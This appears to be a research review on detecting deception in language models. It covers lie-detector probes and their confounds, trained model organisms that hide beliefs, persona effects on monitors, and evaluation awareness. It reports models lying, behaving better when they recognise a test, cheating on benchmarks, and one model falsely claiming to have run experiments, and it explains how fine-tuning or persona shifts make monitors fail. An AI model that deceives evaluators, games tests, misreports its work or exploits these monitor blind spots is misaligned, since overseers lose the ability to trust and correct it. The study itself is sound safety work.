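The false alarms matter less if flagged responses get a second check instead of being blocked. A slower monitor that uses more compute would need to read only the flagged 1.1% of responses. If it also had 90% detection and a 1% false-alarm rate, it would confirm 81 real alarms and about 10 false ones, so 89% of the confirmed alarms would be real. This optimistically assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes.

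### Lie detectors that detect something else

A probe can score well by detecting something that tends to accompany the property of interest, rather than the property itself. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception on three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as its usual self, even if the character would believe it.

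In the first test, true answers followed an ordinary prompt and false ones followed a role-play prompt, so a probe could succeed just by recognizing role-play. In the second, true and false answers both followed the same role-play prompt. In a third test, the true answers broke the prompt's instructions and the false ones obeyed them. For example, when the instruction was to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, the candidate answers were "(13)", which is true but in the wrong format, and "[11]", which is false but in the right one.

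The table gives the AUROC of some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rate true answers as less honest than false ones.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same role-play prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Stories with a reason to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
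| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict given facts | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe from von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

In the last test, seven of the eight earlier probes scored below chance. The other scored 0.96, but it had scored only 0.20 in the first test. Many of these probes apparently track whether an answer follows instructions, which usually coincides with honesty in their training data.

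The new probe's perfect score in the obedience test is unsurprising, because its training data included prompts that ordered the model to answer incorrectly, so obedient answers were not always true. The role-play result is more impressive because the training data contained no role-play characters. But von Klinski and colleagues expect other confounds to remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests for known confounds, yet scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the same role-play prompt.

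Lies may also differ too much for a probe trained on one kind to recognize another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of truth or lie they were trained on, but probes trained on other kinds failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Training one probe on every kind in the study solved this for those kinds, but it is little help against a kind of lie nobody thought to include.

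### When is a model really lying?

To measure a lie detector's accuracy, researchers need answers they know are lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't have enough of these. The most dangerous case is strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve something. But a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be doing so only by reflex, without aiming to mislead her. A model may also be playing a role, or the prompt may have changed what it treats as true.

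Changing the situation can help separate these explanations. A poker player who bluffs to make an opponent fold has no reason to bluff if the opponent has seen the cards. Similarly, if a model keeps giving the same false answer when it can no longer mislead anyone, a reflex becomes a more likely explanation.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tried to build clearer examples. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 model organisms that state a hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One reasons that the user is female and uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but when asked, it says it doesn't know the user's gender.

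They compared how well these trained lies could be detected with how well lies the original models were prompted to tell could be detected. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers classified as honest, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
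| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using the probabilities of answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The researchers fitted each detector anew for each model, so the drop isn't just a result of keeping a probe fixed while the model changes. The first probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often (AUROC 0.75). The researchers set all the thresholds on ordinary instruction data, and a different threshold might have recovered some of that probe's accuracy.

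The detectors also seem to have failed for different reasons. When a prompt gave the original models the same secret about gender, the "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning seems to have caused its later drop. The other two detectors were already close to chance, so they probably couldn't detect this kind of lie even before fine-tuning. More generally, training can make internal monitors miss a behavior.

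A language model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But it had an advantage, because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. The test is partly circular because researchers need some way of detecting a lie to confirm that the model is lying, so they can't include lies that leave no sign anywhere.

Even good results on prompted lies need checking. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%. Across 31 models, however, they found that all four detectors worked better on more capable models when prompts had induced the lies. They think lie detectors could contribute to a wider audit but can't yet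 justify, for example, 95% confidence that a model has no hidden goal.

### Probes and personas

Researchers derive most probes from a model's default persona, the helpful assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, presented at ICML 2026, tested whether this matters by also finding the directions for traits such as assertiveness under other personas. The representation of the same trait differed materially between personas, and these differences corresponded to differences in how well probes worked and how steering affected behavior. A probe may therefore get worse as a model moves away from its default persona, which is when a company most needs the probe to work.

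A moderate change in direction can make a probe miss many more harmful responses. Suppose harmful responses normally score 3 standard deviations above harmless ones, and a new persona turns the relevant direction 60 degrees away from the probe's. The separation halves to 1.5 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves and the harmless ones stay where they were, AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.86, but detection at a 1% false-alarm rate falls from 75% to 20%.

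Some directions learned from one persona can also steer a model under others. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a direction, learned from the assistant persona alone, that predicts which tasks a model prefers. Steering with it under six personas raised the average chance of choosing a given task from about 5% to about 95%. But on open-ended prompts, what the direction encouraged depended on the persona. It seemed to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian.

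A model can have a direction that a search fails to find. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) couldn't find a direction for "evil" in gpt-oss-20b by the usual method, because the model refused to write the examples they needed. But a direction taken from a fine-tuned version worked when they added it to the original model.

### Does recognizing a test change behavior?

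A model can pass a safety test because it recognizes that it is being tested. Developers look for this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in the model's activations as well as its words. They can check whether it affects behavior by steering the activations to suppress it, then repeating the test.

According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, misaligned responses sometimes increased when Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 in this way. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the rate as 0% before steering and 8% after, and concludes that the model had been pretending to be safe. The results also fit a weaker explanation, that recognizing a test may make a model more careful without any plan to deceive the testers. Anthropic later reported "modest increases" in some forms of misaligned behavior after the same kind of intervention on Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted in thezvi's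 *Claude Opus 4.6*.

These results are good evidence that evaluation awareness had some effect in both models, and that behavior in tests can look slightly too good. The effect can differ in other settings. According to *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025), steering models toward test awareness made them carry out more hypothetical harmful tasks. With real data, the effect varied between models, and steering Qwen3 toward unawareness doubled the number of harmful tasks it carried out.

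*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* tested steering on a model that the researchers had trained to write code differently during evaluations. Steering suppressed the model's evaluation awareness and made it act as it would in deployment. This is a cleaner test of the method because the researchers had created the difference themselves and knew what to look for.

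For newer models, there is more published evidence on how common evaluation awareness is than on how it affects behavior. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behavior so far. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts scored high on evaluation awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A high score means that a language model judged the awareness to have shaped a concrete choice. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about how much behavior changed, or in which direction.

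An output test can answer part of that question. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the effect of adding a line to one task saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Cheating fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The author calls the results tentative, and they apply to models that are told about a test, not models that silently suspect one.

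A model's activations can suggest that it suspects a test even when it doesn't say so. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, summarizes figures for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. In 6.5% of turns, the model's activations suggested awareness that it didn't express. It mentioned being tested in only 1.1% of turns, so reading the output alone would have missed most of the cases. But the internal method found no clear sign of awareness in nearly three quarters of the turns where the model did mention being tested.

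Internal readings can also help explain a false statement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a session in which an early version rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new strategy had won "in my runs". The model had no way to run code, so the output alone showed that the statement was false. A tool that translates activations into words described the model as "inventing a narrative" of an experiment it had never run. Anthropic didn't test this description by changing the activations, so the description is evidence that the model represented the claim as false, but not that this representation caused the false report.
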